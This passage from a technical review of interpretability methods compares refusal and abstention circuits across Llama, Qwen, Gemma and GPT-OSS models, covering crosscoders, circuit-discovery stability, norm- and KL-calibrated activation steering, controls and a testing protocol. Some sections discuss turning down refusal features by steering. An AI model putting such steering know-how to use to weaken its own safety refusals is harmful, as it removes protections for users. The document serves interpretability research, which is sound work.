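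This is safety refusal rather than abstention, and the steering results support that reading. With the feature turned down, the model's text became much less coherent, and it usually invented a passage instead of quoting the real one. So the feature controls whether the model declines, but turning it down doesn't give the model the knowledge it needs to answer. A model steered this way would need a working abstention mechanism to avoid making something up.

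The example also shows how two models could share part of a refusal circuit. GPT-OSS-20B might have its own trigger for refusal that feeds into general refusal features like those in other models, or the whole path from copyright to refusal might be unique to it. The crosscoder cannot distinguish these possibilities, because it shows only that one direction has no obvious counterpart in the other model.

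"Exclusive" here also means exclusive relative to one other model. The comparison model did not refuse on copyright grounds, but a third model might. Calling a feature peculiar to OpenAI's models would require comparing them with several other families.

### What a crosscoder could show about the default-refusal circuit

Llama and Qwen would be a good pair for studying abstention, since Kazei's results and Meta's account of Llama's training suggest that the two models' defaults might differ. Researchers could use a crosscoder to look for a "can't answer" feature in both models and check whether the two versions are active on the same questions.

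Jiralerspong and Bricken report no such feature, but their study would probably have missed one. They screened features by asking a language model whether each related to harmful or concerning content, and a feature for not recognising a name might not qualify. They used general web text and chats, in which questions about obscure people are rare, so the crosscoder might not have learned the feature at all. Their alignment procedure also skips special tokens, where many of Gemma's chat-only features are active. The computation that determines whether Claude apologises happens at about that point in the text. A study of abstention should include these tokens and many questions about both known and invented people.

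Suppose such a study found a "can't answer" feature with a relative norm of 0.5. Researchers would first have to check that both models contribute to its activity, because the norm measures only how strongly a feature writes to each model, while step 2 lets it read from either. *fmxcoders* (2026) finds a similar problem in crosscoders trained on many layers of one model, where features write to all the layers about equally but only one or two layers drive their activity. If Llama alone determined when the "can't answer" feature was active, the feature's direction in Qwen might reflect whatever Qwen does on the same questions.

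Even if both models contributed, they could have opposite defaults. Consider again the two constructed models with opposite defaults, whose units had the activities $(1,1,0,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$ on two questions with stored answers and two without. One crosscoder feature, active only on the last two questions, can reconstruct both perfectly:

| | Constant | Feature's direction | Reconstruction on the four questions |
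|---|---|---|---|
| Declines by default | 1 | −1 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| Answers by default | 0 | +1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |

Both directions have length 1, so the relative norm is 0.5 and the feature counts as fully shared. The crosscoder could instead give each model its own exclusive feature. The original penalty is the same either way, because the active directions have a total length of 4 over the four questions. But the shared feature uses only two activations, while the exclusive features use four. BatchTopK would therefore favour the shared feature and hide the difference that matters most here, even though it is better at avoiding false differences.

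Real training text includes much more than questions about people, so a default probably wouldn't be fully absorbed into a constant. It might appear as a feature that is active in every dialogue. But the example shows why a shared feature doesn't prove that two circuits are wired alike. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues likewise leave open whether the differences they find reflect different computations or only different representations.

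Anthropic's account of Claude depends on connections between features, but a crosscoder trained on one middle layer contains none. In 2024, Lindsey and colleagues suggested that crosscoders spanning several layers could simplify the study of circuits, but warned that the resulting causal description would probably differ from what the model does. For now, a crosscoder is most useful for choosing which features to examine in each model. Researchers would then have to trace what activates those features.

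## Does circuit discovery find the same circuit in different models?

Circuit discovery looks directly for the connections that a single-layer crosscoder leaves out. Researchers choose a behaviour, test which connections inside a model affect it, and keep those. The resulting circuit can change considerably between two runs on the *same* model, so a difference between the circuits found in Llama and Qwen may not reflect a difference between the models.

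### From a pair of prompts to a circuit

Most methods treat a transformer as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLP layers, and an edge connects each component to every later component that reads its output. A common test task is indirect object identification (IOI), where a model should continue "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Discovery then takes four steps:

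1. Write a contrasting prompt with a different right answer, here by making Mary the one who gives the drink. Run both prompts and record every component's output.
2. Run the original prompt again, but along one edge send the value recorded on the contrasting prompt. Researchers call this activation patching.
3. Measure how far the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" falls. The fall is the edge's importance for this pair of prompts.
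4. Average the importance over many pairs and keep the most important edges.

ACDC, a widely used automated method, tests edges one at a time and removes an edge if patching it changes the output by less than a threshold. This is slow, since even Pythia-410M has about 80,000 edges. Faster methods such as EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) use gradients to estimate the importance of all edges.

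Researchers then check the circuit's faithfulness, which is the share of the behaviour that the circuit reproduces when they patch everything outside it. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, use this formula:

$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(G)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the preference for the right answer, $G$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit, and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything patched. If the preference is 4 in the full model, −2 with everything patched and 2.8 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is $4.8/6=0.8$.

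The usual measure of edge overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Suppose one circuit has four edges, another has five, and they share three. Together they contain six different edges, so the overlap is $3/6=0.5$.

The contrasting prompt limits what the method can find, so the method can miss the default-refusal circuit. Suppose the original prompt is the question about Michael Batkin and the contrast is the one about Michael Jordan. In Anthropic's account, the dialogue features that activate "can't answer" are active on both. Patching them replaces each value with a nearly identical one, so the output hardly changes and the method discards those edges. The remaining circuit could still have a faithfulness of 1, because the discarded edges keep supplying the default during the test. To find the default, researchers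 would need to use a different contrast, such as the same question without the chat format, or replace activations with zeros.

### Earlier comparisons between models

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, tracked circuits for four simple tasks during the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. For each model and checkpoint, they looked for the smallest circuit that reached 80% of the full model's performance.

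Individual heads changed roles during training. In Pythia-160M, one head in layer 4 started copying the correct name to the output after about 4 billion tokens, then abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Late in training, a head in layer 5 stopped predicting the next item in a sequence (such as "12" after "11"), and a head in layer 11 did more of this instead. The model's performance stayed stable throughout.

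To check whether the algorithm also stayed the same, Tigges and colleagues divided the IOI circuit into three steps. Some heads detect the repeated name, others use this to direct attention away from it, and a third group produces the remaining name. They then measured how much of each step depended on the expected heads. The share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. These shares changed little once the circuit had formed, and were also high in the larger models.

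This is fairly good evidence that the same algorithm can persist when the components that carry it out change, but all the models come from one family and share their training data. There is also weak evidence that families differ. Copy suppression heads lower the probability of words that have already appeared. In the IOI circuit, they made performance worse in GPT-2 Small, where researchers first described the circuit, but improved it in Pythia.

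Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, compared Pythia-160M with a 130-million-parameter Mamba model. Unlike Pythia, Mamba has no attention heads. It carries information forward in a running state, and a small convolution mixes each token with its neighbours. The team studied induction, where a model that has seen "A B" predicts B when A appears again.

In a transformer, one head records which token came before each position, and a second head uses this record to find the token B that followed A. Wang and colleagues patched Mamba's components and found that the state in layer 17 of 24 mattered most. The convolution in that layer combines A with B, but writes the result to the state one position after B. They conclude that both models use the same algorithm, with this "off-by-one" difference in Mamba's implementation. They acknowledge that they did not quantify how similar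 the circuits are.

One study measured the similarity of features in Pythia and Mamba by training sparse autoencoders on both models and finding the best match for each Pythia feature. The average correlation was 0.74 with Mamba, 0.76 with a Pythia model trained from another seed, and 0.81 between two autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model. Changing the architecture therefore lowered the average correlation by only 0.02 more than changing the seed did. But the closest matches were mostly simple features that respond to single tokens, and Pythia and Mamba share a tokenizer and training data, which Llama and Qwen do not.

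A later comparison, *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026), is less encouraging because it reports an activation similarity of 0.78 between Mamba and transformer circuits but a functional similarity of only 0.23. These figures come from different measures, so the gap between them is weak evidence by itself.

### How much does the circuit change between runs?

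In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether different circuits in one model imply different mechanisms. They used a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", then some unrelated tokens, then "A B C", and must predict D. They varied only how common the tokens were in the model's training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They ran ACDC three times for each of the five conditions on five Pythia models, with new tokens each time, and obtained 75 circuits.

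In the larger models, overlap looks low both between conditions and between runs of the same condition. We can normalise it as we did earlier for retrained models. The ceiling is the overlap between runs of the same condition. The floor is the overlap expected by chance, which is about $p/(2-p)$ for two circuits that each keep a random fraction $p$ of the edges.

| Model | Edges kept | Floor | Overlap between conditions | Overlap within a condition | Normalised agreement |
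|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 30.9% | 0.18 | 0.763 | 0.795 | 0.95 |
| Pythia-160M | 12.3% | 0.07 | 0.557 | 0.589 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-410M | 4.4% | 0.02 | 0.430 | 0.446 | 0.96 |
| Pythia-1B | 9.1% | 0.05 | 0.465 | 0.478 | 0.97 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.8% | 0.01 | 0.366 | 0.385 | 0.95 |

The last column shows that changing the condition adds little to the variation already present between runs. Without that comparison, a researcher could take the 0.366 for Pythia-1.4B as evidence that the model handles rare and common tokens with largely different circuits.

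Edges that appeared in only one condition were especially unreliable. Between 87% and 93% of them turned up in just one of the three runs, while between 57% and 82% of the edges common to all five conditions turned up in all three.

The differences in structure had almost no effect on function. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tested a circuit from one run on the data from another run of the same condition, average accuracy in each model was between 99.0% and 101.7% of what it had been on the circuit's own data. They also added the edges specific to one condition to the edges common to all conditions. This improved accuracy on the other conditions by 81–97% as much as on that condition. This is probably because the model has several routes that can do the same work, and small differences in the data affect which ones ACDC keeps.

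To check that these tests could detect a real difference, the team trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that six of them used different components for each rule. In these models, the tests found differences in both structure and function.

How circuits are tested and discovered matters for any comparison between families. Many studies test a circuit by keeping all the outgoing edges of every component in it, including edges that the discovery method discarded. For the edges common to all conditions, this more lenient test gave accuracies of 0.51–0.99, compared with 0.12–0.62 when only the selected edges were kept. Circuits of the same size from two discovery methods, ACDC and EAP-IG, had an overlap of only 0.28–0.60, so someone comparing Llama's ACDC circuit with Qwen's EAP-IG circuit could easily mistake a difference between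 methods for a difference between models.

Circuit discovery is also unstable in models other than Pythia and on tasks other than copying. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) studied three such tasks in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They reran circuit discovery on 100 resampled versions of each dataset, and also varied the prompts and the settings. Small changes produced very different circuits. In GPT-2 Small, the importance of each edge varied widely from one prompt to the next even when they calculated it exactly. They recommend that researchers routinely resample their data and report how stable the circuit is.

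### One circuit can contain two mechanisms

Unstable edges can make one mechanism look like several. Rai and colleagues show that the opposite error can also happen, because a single faithful circuit can combine largely unrelated mechanisms.

They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct two tasks, addition and entity binding. In entity binding, the model reads which object is in which box and must name the object in a given box. The circuit for each task failed on the other, but a circuit found on an equal mixture of both tasks did well on each:

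| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% were in both of the separate circuits, 70% were in only one, and 2% were in neither. A faithfulness score does not show whether a circuit is mixed in this way.

A circuit found on one version of a task can fail on another version of the same task. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter but not the task itself. They found a circuit for each variant in GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and tested it on the other variants. They counted a failure only when the loss of faithfulness exceeded the noise estimated by resampling. Of 136 pairs of variants, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in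 one direction and 7 in neither. In Qwen, the circuit for naming the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that question, but only 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object.

This need not contradict Bayat Makou and colleagues, whose circuits transferred almost everywhere. They changed only the frequency of the tokens, which is a smaller change than a new sentence structure. The results also agree where the tasks are most alike. For all nine pairs of variants of a sequence-copying task, the circuits transferred in both directions in all three models.

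Edge overlap poorly predicted which circuits would transfer. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in only one, and 0.45 for pairs that transferred in neither.

A study of abstention could easily run into this problem. A model might use one mechanism to decline questions about an invented athlete and another to decline questions about an obscure researcher's papers, even though both seem to be the same task of declining when the subject is unfamiliar. A dataset that pooled the two could produce one faithful circuit containing both mechanisms. If another model family used only one of them, the comparison would show partial overlap, and it would be unclear why.

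### Is there only one correct circuit?

There may be no single correct circuit, although we have so far treated variation between circuits as noise around one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. On average, each circuit had about 536 valid interpretations as a combination of logic gates.

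They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for places in the network that matched it under intervention. They tried two algorithms and found perfect matches for both, 159 in total.

Non-uniqueness weakens evidence that a circuit is shared as well as evidence that it isn't. Suppose a team looks for Anthropic's default-refusal circuit in Llama and Qwen and finds a good match in each. If a circuit that answers by default would have matched just as well, the team has learned little about either model's default. The team should therefore also try to fit the answer-by-default circuit, using the same amount of search, and report how well it fits.

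It is uncertain how severe this problem is in language models. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. When they trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number fell, at least up to four gates. Language models are much larger, which may make the problem worse, but they are also trained on far more tasks, which may make it milder. Bayat Makou and colleagues found many interchangeable circuits in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, which suggests that scale alone doesn't solve the problem.

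Méloux and colleagues consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. If the aim is to predict or control a model, several explanations may serve equally well. A developer who wants Llama to invent fewer biographies could reasonably use any circuit that achieves this. But the rival explanations disagree about whether Llama declines *by default*, so we need to choose between them to answer that question.

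### What can we compare between families?

Within one model, we can test a circuit found in one run on the data from another, but we can't run Llama's circuit inside Qwen. We also can't directly calculate the edge overlap between the two models' circuits, because the numbering of heads is arbitrary and the models have different graphs. Any comparison has to use something that doesn't depend on the numbering.

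One way to compare circuits across models is by the roles of their parts. Tigges and colleagues defined heads by what they do and measured how each step depended on the one before. Another way is to compare which variants of a task share a circuit in each model. Rai and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison of this kind. For entity binding, 19 of 51 pairs of variants transferred in both directions in Llama, but only 9 of 50 did in Qwen, so Qwen may use more specialised mechanisms for this task.

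A third option, from *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), is to compare how a model groups tasks. To find a circuit, the method uses several paraphrases of each prompt instead of contrasting prompts. It calculates how the task's loss would change with each of the model's weights and looks for directions of change that recur across prompts. It then ranks components by how strongly they contribute to these directions. If two tasks use similar directions within the same component, the component probably does similar work for both.

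In GPT-2 Small, twelve tasks fell into four groups, such as numeric comparison and factual recall, plus two tasks that fit no group. Nine attention heads in the first three layers contributed to all twelve tasks, while more specialised heads were mostly in layers 7 to 11. Some of these heads may be less specialised than Zhang and colleagues suggest. They describe two heads as driving numeric comparison with no notable effect on the other ten tasks, but their table shows significant negative effects on four of those ten.

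Repeating the analysis on another model would show whether the same tasks group together and whether the shared components sit at the same depth. Two models could agree on the groups but differ in depth, similar to what Wilam found in code models. Zhang and colleagues also apply their method to Pythia-160M, which suits this comparison because it has the same number of layers and heads as GPT-2 Small.

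Whichever option researchers choose, they should first measure how closely repeated runs on the same model agree. For abstention, they could run circuit discovery several times on Llama and on Qwen, using new names each time, and keep only the edges that recur in most runs. They should also test each circuit on kinds of subject they did not use to find it. A difference between the families counts as evidence only if it clearly exceeds the differences between runs on the same model. Even then, researchers should check that the models respond differently to the same intervention, such as silencing the signals for known and unknown subjects.

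## How can the same intervention be applied fairly to different models?

An intervention can reveal a difference between two models only if it is equivalent in both, and copying the settings from one model to the other doesn't make it equivalent. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) used a coefficient of 100 to steer Gemma 2 9B towards refusal and 2.5 for Llama 3 8B. With these coefficients swapped, Gemma would probably have barely changed and Llama would probably have produced nonsense, and either result could be mistaken for a difference between model families.

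### Questions, prompts and judges

Suppose Llama and Qwen have the same circuit, but Llama has learned about more athletes. Given the same list of names, Qwen would decline to answer more often, so a push towards "known" would have more refusals to reverse in Qwen. To avoid mistaking this for a difference between the circuits, researchers have to check which athletes each model has learned about.

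Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, sorted 4,000 questions by how Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B answered them, using each model's most likely answer and five random samples. But if the right answer has a 5% chance of appearing in each sample, all five will miss it 77% of the time ($0.95^5$). Invented names avoid this problem because there is nothing to know about them. For real names, the main comparison should use questions that all the models can answer or none can, since sorting separately for each model would test them on different subject matter.

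The prompt format matters a lot, because Claude declined the Batkin question only in the chat format. Sadeghi and Becker used plain text without a chat template. Their prompt also asked for "I don't know" where appropriate and demonstrated it with an invented person, so a model might abstain because of the prompt, whatever it does by default in a chat. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) gave each of four models its native format, which is better for testing a default. Using Llama's template for every model would put the others in an unfamiliar kind of dialogue, even though it would look consistent.

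The intervention also has to be applied at token positions that serve the same function in each model. Raj started steering where the instruction ends and the answer begins, although the tokens at that point differ between models. A direction read at the last token of a person's name may represent recognition, while one read just before the reply may represent the decision to decline. Sadeghi and Becker read their "unknown" direction at the end of the prompt, and abstentions made up 68–92% of the examples that defined it. Silencing such a direction might stop a model from declining even if it declines by default.

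Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, removes sampling noise. As *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) explains, any difference between outputs then comes from the steering strength, and a run at zero strength checks for other drift. But greedy decoding turns small preferences into all-or-nothing outcomes. If one model declines with a probability of 49% and another with 10%, both answer under greedy decoding, and very slight steering toward declining changes only the first model's decision. Researchers should therefore report the change in the odds of declining as well as the final decision.

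The method used to judge responses can make models seem to agree when they don't. Sadeghi and Becker counted an answer as an abstention if it was empty or contained a phrase from a fixed list, so an intervention that made a model produce no text would count as a success. A phrase list can also miss one family's usual wording. Raj used a language model as the judge and hid which model and condition each response came from, but did not check the judge's scores against human ratings.

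Excluding broken responses can also bias the comparison between models. In Raj's study, 12 of 288 sets of responses included a response that never finished, and all 12 came from Llama 3.1. Removing them makes Llama look more stable under steering than it was. Counting incoherent or unfinished responses as a separate outcome would be better.

### Why raw coefficients don't compare

The effect of steering depends partly on the size of the residual stream vector. At the layers Sadeghi and Becker used, that vector's typical length (norm) was about 10 in Llama, 40 in Qwen and 40,000 in Gemma. A steering vector of length 5 is therefore about half the typical norm in Llama, an eighth in Qwen and one eight-thousandth in Gemma.

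*Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) needed steering coefficients of 8–14 in Llama and 200–1,200 in Gemma. It attributes this gap mainly to how the two models' sparse autoencoders scale their directions. But its steering formula divides each direction by its length, which removes that scale, so different activation norms are a more likely reason.

Comparisons that use the same raw coefficient can be misleading even within one model family. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, found that a fixed raw coefficient moved activations in different sizes of Qwen3 by between 12% and 27% of their norm, with no clear relation to model size. In the uncorrected analysis, steering seemed to work better as models grew from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Correcting any one of three things removed this trend: the raw units, the choice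 of score, or the use of a fixed layer and strength.

### Scaling by activation norm

The simplest remedy is to set the push as a fraction $c$ of the activation's own norm:

$$h' = h + c\,\|h\|\,\hat v$$

Here $\hat v$ is the steering direction, scaled to length 1. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) recalculates the norm at every token, which is safer than using one average for the whole text. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), the average norm in Qwen was about 1,577 over the prompt but 840 over the generated text, so the same push was 63% of the prompt average and 119% of the generated-text average.

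Scaling by the norm makes very different coefficients comparable. *Rule vs.Consequence* (2026) used coefficients of 60 in Qwen and 2 in Llama to produce pushes of the same relative size, and their effects were similar. But the norm can be a poor guide to how large a push should be. In *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a push equal to the full norm would have been about seven times as large as the difference between frightening and neutral scenes that it was meant to imitate.

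Pushing activations by the same fraction of their norm can still affect models differently. In Gemma, a push of a tenth of the norm disturbed predictions about 100 times as much as Sadeghi and Becker wanted, so they used a hundredth. Their variance figures suggest this may be because Gemma's activations vary less relative to their norm. Within one class of text, Llama's activations typically lie about 6 units from their average, compared with a norm of 10, while Gemma's lie roughly 4,600 units away, compared with a norm of 40,000. A push of a tenth of the norm is therefore about a sixth of the normal spread in Llama, but nearly all of it in Gemma.

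### Matching the effect on a reference behaviour

Another remedy is to adjust the strength until every model shows the same effect. Joad and colleagues used the smallest strength that produced refusals on at least 90% of harmful prompts while keeping refusals of harmless ones below a threshold. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) similarly calibrates steering methods to reach the same average score for a concept before comparing them.

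Calibrating an intervention's strength on a reference behaviour is circular if that behaviour is the one under study. If researchers tune the strength until Llama and Qwen both decline 90% of questions, they can't then report the matching rates as a finding. They can still compare side effects, such as how much each model's other predictions changed. Or they can calibrate on something else, such as sentiment, but then they have to assume that a model which is easy to steer on sentiment is equally easy to steer on abstention.

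### An equal side-effect budget

Sadeghi and Becker instead fix how much an intervention may change the model's predictions on unrelated text. They measure this with

$$K=\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x\in N}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_T(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

where $N$ is a set of neutral sentences (200 from Wikipedia articles in their study), and $p_0$ and $p_T$ are the probabilities of the next token without and with the intervention. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is $\sum_v p_0(v)\ln\big(p_0(v)/p_T(v)\big)$ over all possible next tokens $v$. It is zero if nothing changes.

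For example, suppose a sentence has three possible next tokens, and steering changes their probabilities from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The divergence is

$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.5}+0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.3}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.2}\approx 0.109+0-0.069=0.040$$

A $K$ of 0.040 is more than 20 times the budgets that Sadeghi and Becker used for steering towards "unknown", which were between 0.0012 and 0.0018. For small pushes, $K$ grows with the square of the strength, so reducing the strength to a fifth would lower $K$ from 0.040 to about 0.0016.

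Researchers rarely hit the budget exactly, so they measure the effect at several strengths and interpolate. Because $\sqrt K$ grows roughly in proportion to strength, Sadeghi and Becker interpolate in $\sqrt K$. Here is an invented comparison with a budget of 0.0016, for which $\sqrt K=0.04$:

| | Strength (fraction of norm) | $K$ | $\sqrt K$ | Rise in abstention (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
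| Model A | 0.05 | 0.0004 | 0.02 | 6 |
| Model A | 0.15 | 0.0036 | 0.06 | 18 |
| Model B | 0.10 | 0.0009 | 0.03 | 5 |
| Model B | 0.20 | 0.0036 | 0.06 | 14 |

For model A, the budget lies halfway between the two measurements, which gives a rise of 12 points. For model B, it lies a third of the way, which gives $5+\tfrac13(14-5)=8$ points. At an equal strength of 0.10, the rises would have been about 12 points for A and 5 for B, so scaling by norm alone would have exaggerated the difference between the models.

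Sadeghi and Becker set the budget separately for each model, because they mainly compared directions within a model. Llama's budget for "unknown" was a third smaller than Qwen's and Gemma's. A comparison between families should use the same budget for every model.

Interventions that disturb two models equally on neutral text may disturb them unequally on the task. For example, pushing a model towards "can't answer" may barely affect how it continues an encyclopaedia sentence, which contains no question, but overwhelm it in a chat. Sadeghi and Becker also tried rotating activations, with a gate that limited the rotation depending on the activation. In Llama, the gate was open up to ten times as far on the task as on neutral text, while in Gemma the difference was small. Also measuring $K$ on harmless chat requests, such as "put this sentence in the past tense", would reveal some of these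 mismatches.

Budgets based on capabilities have the same limitation. Raj allowed steering to lower the score on each of three benchmarks by at most 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. With the 3-point budget, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of maths problems that was not one of the three benchmarks, fell by about 10 points on average, although most of the individual drops were within the noise.

The KL budget seems the best main rule, because it measures the intervention's effect on the model and doesn't depend on the behaviour under study. But a single budget isn't enough. Wu, Zhao and Chen found that the effect of steering rises with strength, peaks and then falls as the output degrades, so the same budget could put one model before its peak and another past it.

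### Choosing the layer

Researchers could intervene at the same relative depth in every model. This prevents them from picking a favourable layer afterwards, but it assumes that different families perform the same processing at the same relative depth. Sadeghi and Becker used 44% of the depth, while *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering* used 75%. Raj scanned all the layers and found that the best ones were at 35–52% of the depth in two Llama models and Mistral, but at 63–70% in Qwen2.5.

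The choice of layer can reverse a comparison between models. Sadeghi and Becker repeated their truthfulness experiment at ten depths. Steering changed Llama's preference for true answers more than Qwen's at 31% of the depth (0.46 against 0.27), but less at 44% (0.33 against 0.60). The steering budget also varied with the layer, so part of this reversal may be due to a difference in steering strength. Probe performance hardly changed from 38% of the depth onwards, so it is a poor guide to where to steer.

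Sweeping over layers is fair to each model, provided that researchers choose the layer on separate data and try the same number of layers in each model. Wu, Zhao and Chen first fixed the layer at two-thirds of the depth and the push at the full norm. With these settings, the share of concepts they could steer varied erratically between 25% and 88% across sizes of Qwen3. When they chose both settings using other concepts, the share rose to 71–100%, and a layer at about 80% of the depth worked best in every model.

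For abstention, the layer with the largest effect may be the wrong one, because intervening very late in the model can promote the words "I apologize" without involving recognition. The sweep should therefore be used to find the layer where changing the *recognition* signal most affects whether the model declines to answer.

A third option is to learn which layers correspond, for example by fitting a map from each Llama layer to each Qwen layer and keeping the pair that fits best on neutral text. This helps if the two models perform the same computation at different depths. But it has the same weaknesses as the similarity scores discussed earlier, especially when researchers keep the best of many pairs. A sweep is simpler and tests causal effects directly, so it is probably the better default.

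### Controls

A model might refuse more often after any disturbance. Testing random directions at the same side-effect budget shows how much of an effect comes from disturbance alone, but one random direction isn't enough. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a single random direction reduced the frequency of one category of output by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at another. Raj used 20 random directions for each setting, and their average effect was close to zero.

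Random directions are also easy to beat. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) replayed 960 interventions on Qwen3-14B and found that random directions were nearly perpendicular to the real one. A stricter control rebuilds the direction after randomly swapping which example in each contrasting pair counts as positive. But about a quarter of these rebuilt directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real one, and every rebuilt direction that beat the real one's average effect had a similarity above 0.8. Those controls closely resembled the direction they were supposed to test, so researchers should report each control's similarity to it.

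The direction for an unrelated concept, such as sentiment, is a useful control because, unlike a random direction, it reflects something the model represents. If pushing towards negative sentiment raises abstention as much as pushing towards "unknown", the effect isn't specific to knowledge. When a direction comes from another model through a transfer map, researchers should also fit the map on shuffled pairs of texts. If the direction this map produces still works, the effect doesn't depend on matching the two models' representations.

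These controls guard against false positives. To interpret a failure to find a circuit, researchers also need to test the protocol on a circuit they already know exists in every model. Copying a repeated sequence is a good candidate, since Rai and colleagues found circuits for it in both Llama and Qwen. If researchers can't use a protocol to change what Qwen copies, then failing to find a default-refusal circuit in Qwen with that protocol is little evidence that Qwen lacks one.

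### Swapping activity within and between models

An interchange intervention is a form of activation patching. It avoids choosing a strength, because it inserts activity that the model itself produced. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) used the method to test whether a network follows a proposed algorithm. For the default-refusal circuit, it could work like this:

1. Ask about Michael Jordan (the source) and record the activity at a chosen layer.
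2. Ask about Michael Batkin (the target), but replace the part of the activity thought to represent recognition with the part from the Jordan run.
3. Check whether the model now names a sport, as the proposed algorithm predicts.
4. Repeat with many pairs. The share of swaps with the predicted result is the interchange accuracy.

The relevant part may be spread over many neurons. Distributed alignment search, introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), therefore learns a rotation $Q$ that collects it into a few coordinates:

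$$h'=Q^{-1}\big((I-D)\,Q\,h_{\text{target}}+D\,Q\,h_{\text{source}}\big)$$

The matrix $D$ selects the coordinates to swap, and $I-D$ keeps the rest. If the rotated target is $(2,5,1)$, the rotated source is $(-3,4,7)$, and $D$ selects the first coordinate, the result before rotating back is $(-3,5,1)$.

Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, extends this to swaps between models by learning one rotation for each. To put activity from model B into model A, the formula becomes

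$$h_A'=Q_A^{-1}\big((I-D_A)\,Q_A h_A+D_B\,Q_B h_B\big)$$

where $D_B$ also pads or trims the result to fit model A's width. Grant trains the rotations on swaps in both directions and within each model, and reports the accuracy of the worst direction.

These swaps are a stricter test than model stitching, which maps all of model A's activity into model B, where the computation then finishes. The map can use information that A contains but doesn't use, so stitching may succeed even when the models work differently. In networks trained to count objects, stitching was nearly perfect through only two dimensions, while the swaps needed about four.

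Swaps can also reveal differences that similarity scores miss. Grant compared recurrent networks, which carry a running count, with transformers that recount at every step. Their hidden states had fairly high similarity scores, but swaps between them mostly failed. But most of Grant's experiments use small networks and number tasks, and the only language models were fine-tuned versions of one 1.5-billion-parameter model, so it is unclear how well the method works between large models from different families.

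Swaps can't reveal a default, and neither can steering between "known" and "unknown". Every swap between the two constructed models with opposite defaults would succeed, so researchers still need to silence the recognition signals. A learned rotation may also fit more than one algorithm, a problem that Méloux and colleagues raised for circuits.

Setting a sparse feature to zero silences it, but zero may not be a neutral value along a direction. Suppose known names have a value of 9 along a direction and unknown names have a value of 3. Zero is then further towards "unknown" than any real unknown name, and a model that answers by default might start to decline. A better neutral value is the average over chat requests that name nobody.

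### A protocol for three families

The protocol below would test the default-refusal circuit in chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Its thresholds are judgement calls, but researchers should fix them, along with the intervention's layer and strength, before looking at the test questions. They should also expect unclear results. Sadeghi and Becker fixed their rules in advance, and nine of their twelve comparisons between models were inconclusive.

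| Step | Procedure in each model | Rule fixed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Sort real names by one greedy and ten sampled answers. Keep those that all three models know or all don't, and add invented names. Use half for tuning and half for testing. | At least 200 known and 200 unknown names for testing |
| Baseline | Use the model's own chat template and greedy decoding. Use one blinded judge that separates abstention, safety refusal, answers and incoherent text, and have people check a sample from each family. | The model declines at least 70% of unknown names and at most 10% of known ones. Otherwise, exclude it. |
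| Positive control | In a copying task, swap in the activity for a different token. | The model copies the new token in at least 80% of cases. Otherwise, a negative result doesn't count. |
| Layer | Find the recognition direction at the last token of the name. Try ten relative depths on the tuning questions. | Keep the depth where the direction most affects declining, and report all ten. |
| Strength | Use a budget of $K=0.002$ on neutral sentences, and report $K$ on harmless chat requests. | The conclusion also holds at a quarter of the budget and at four times the budget. |
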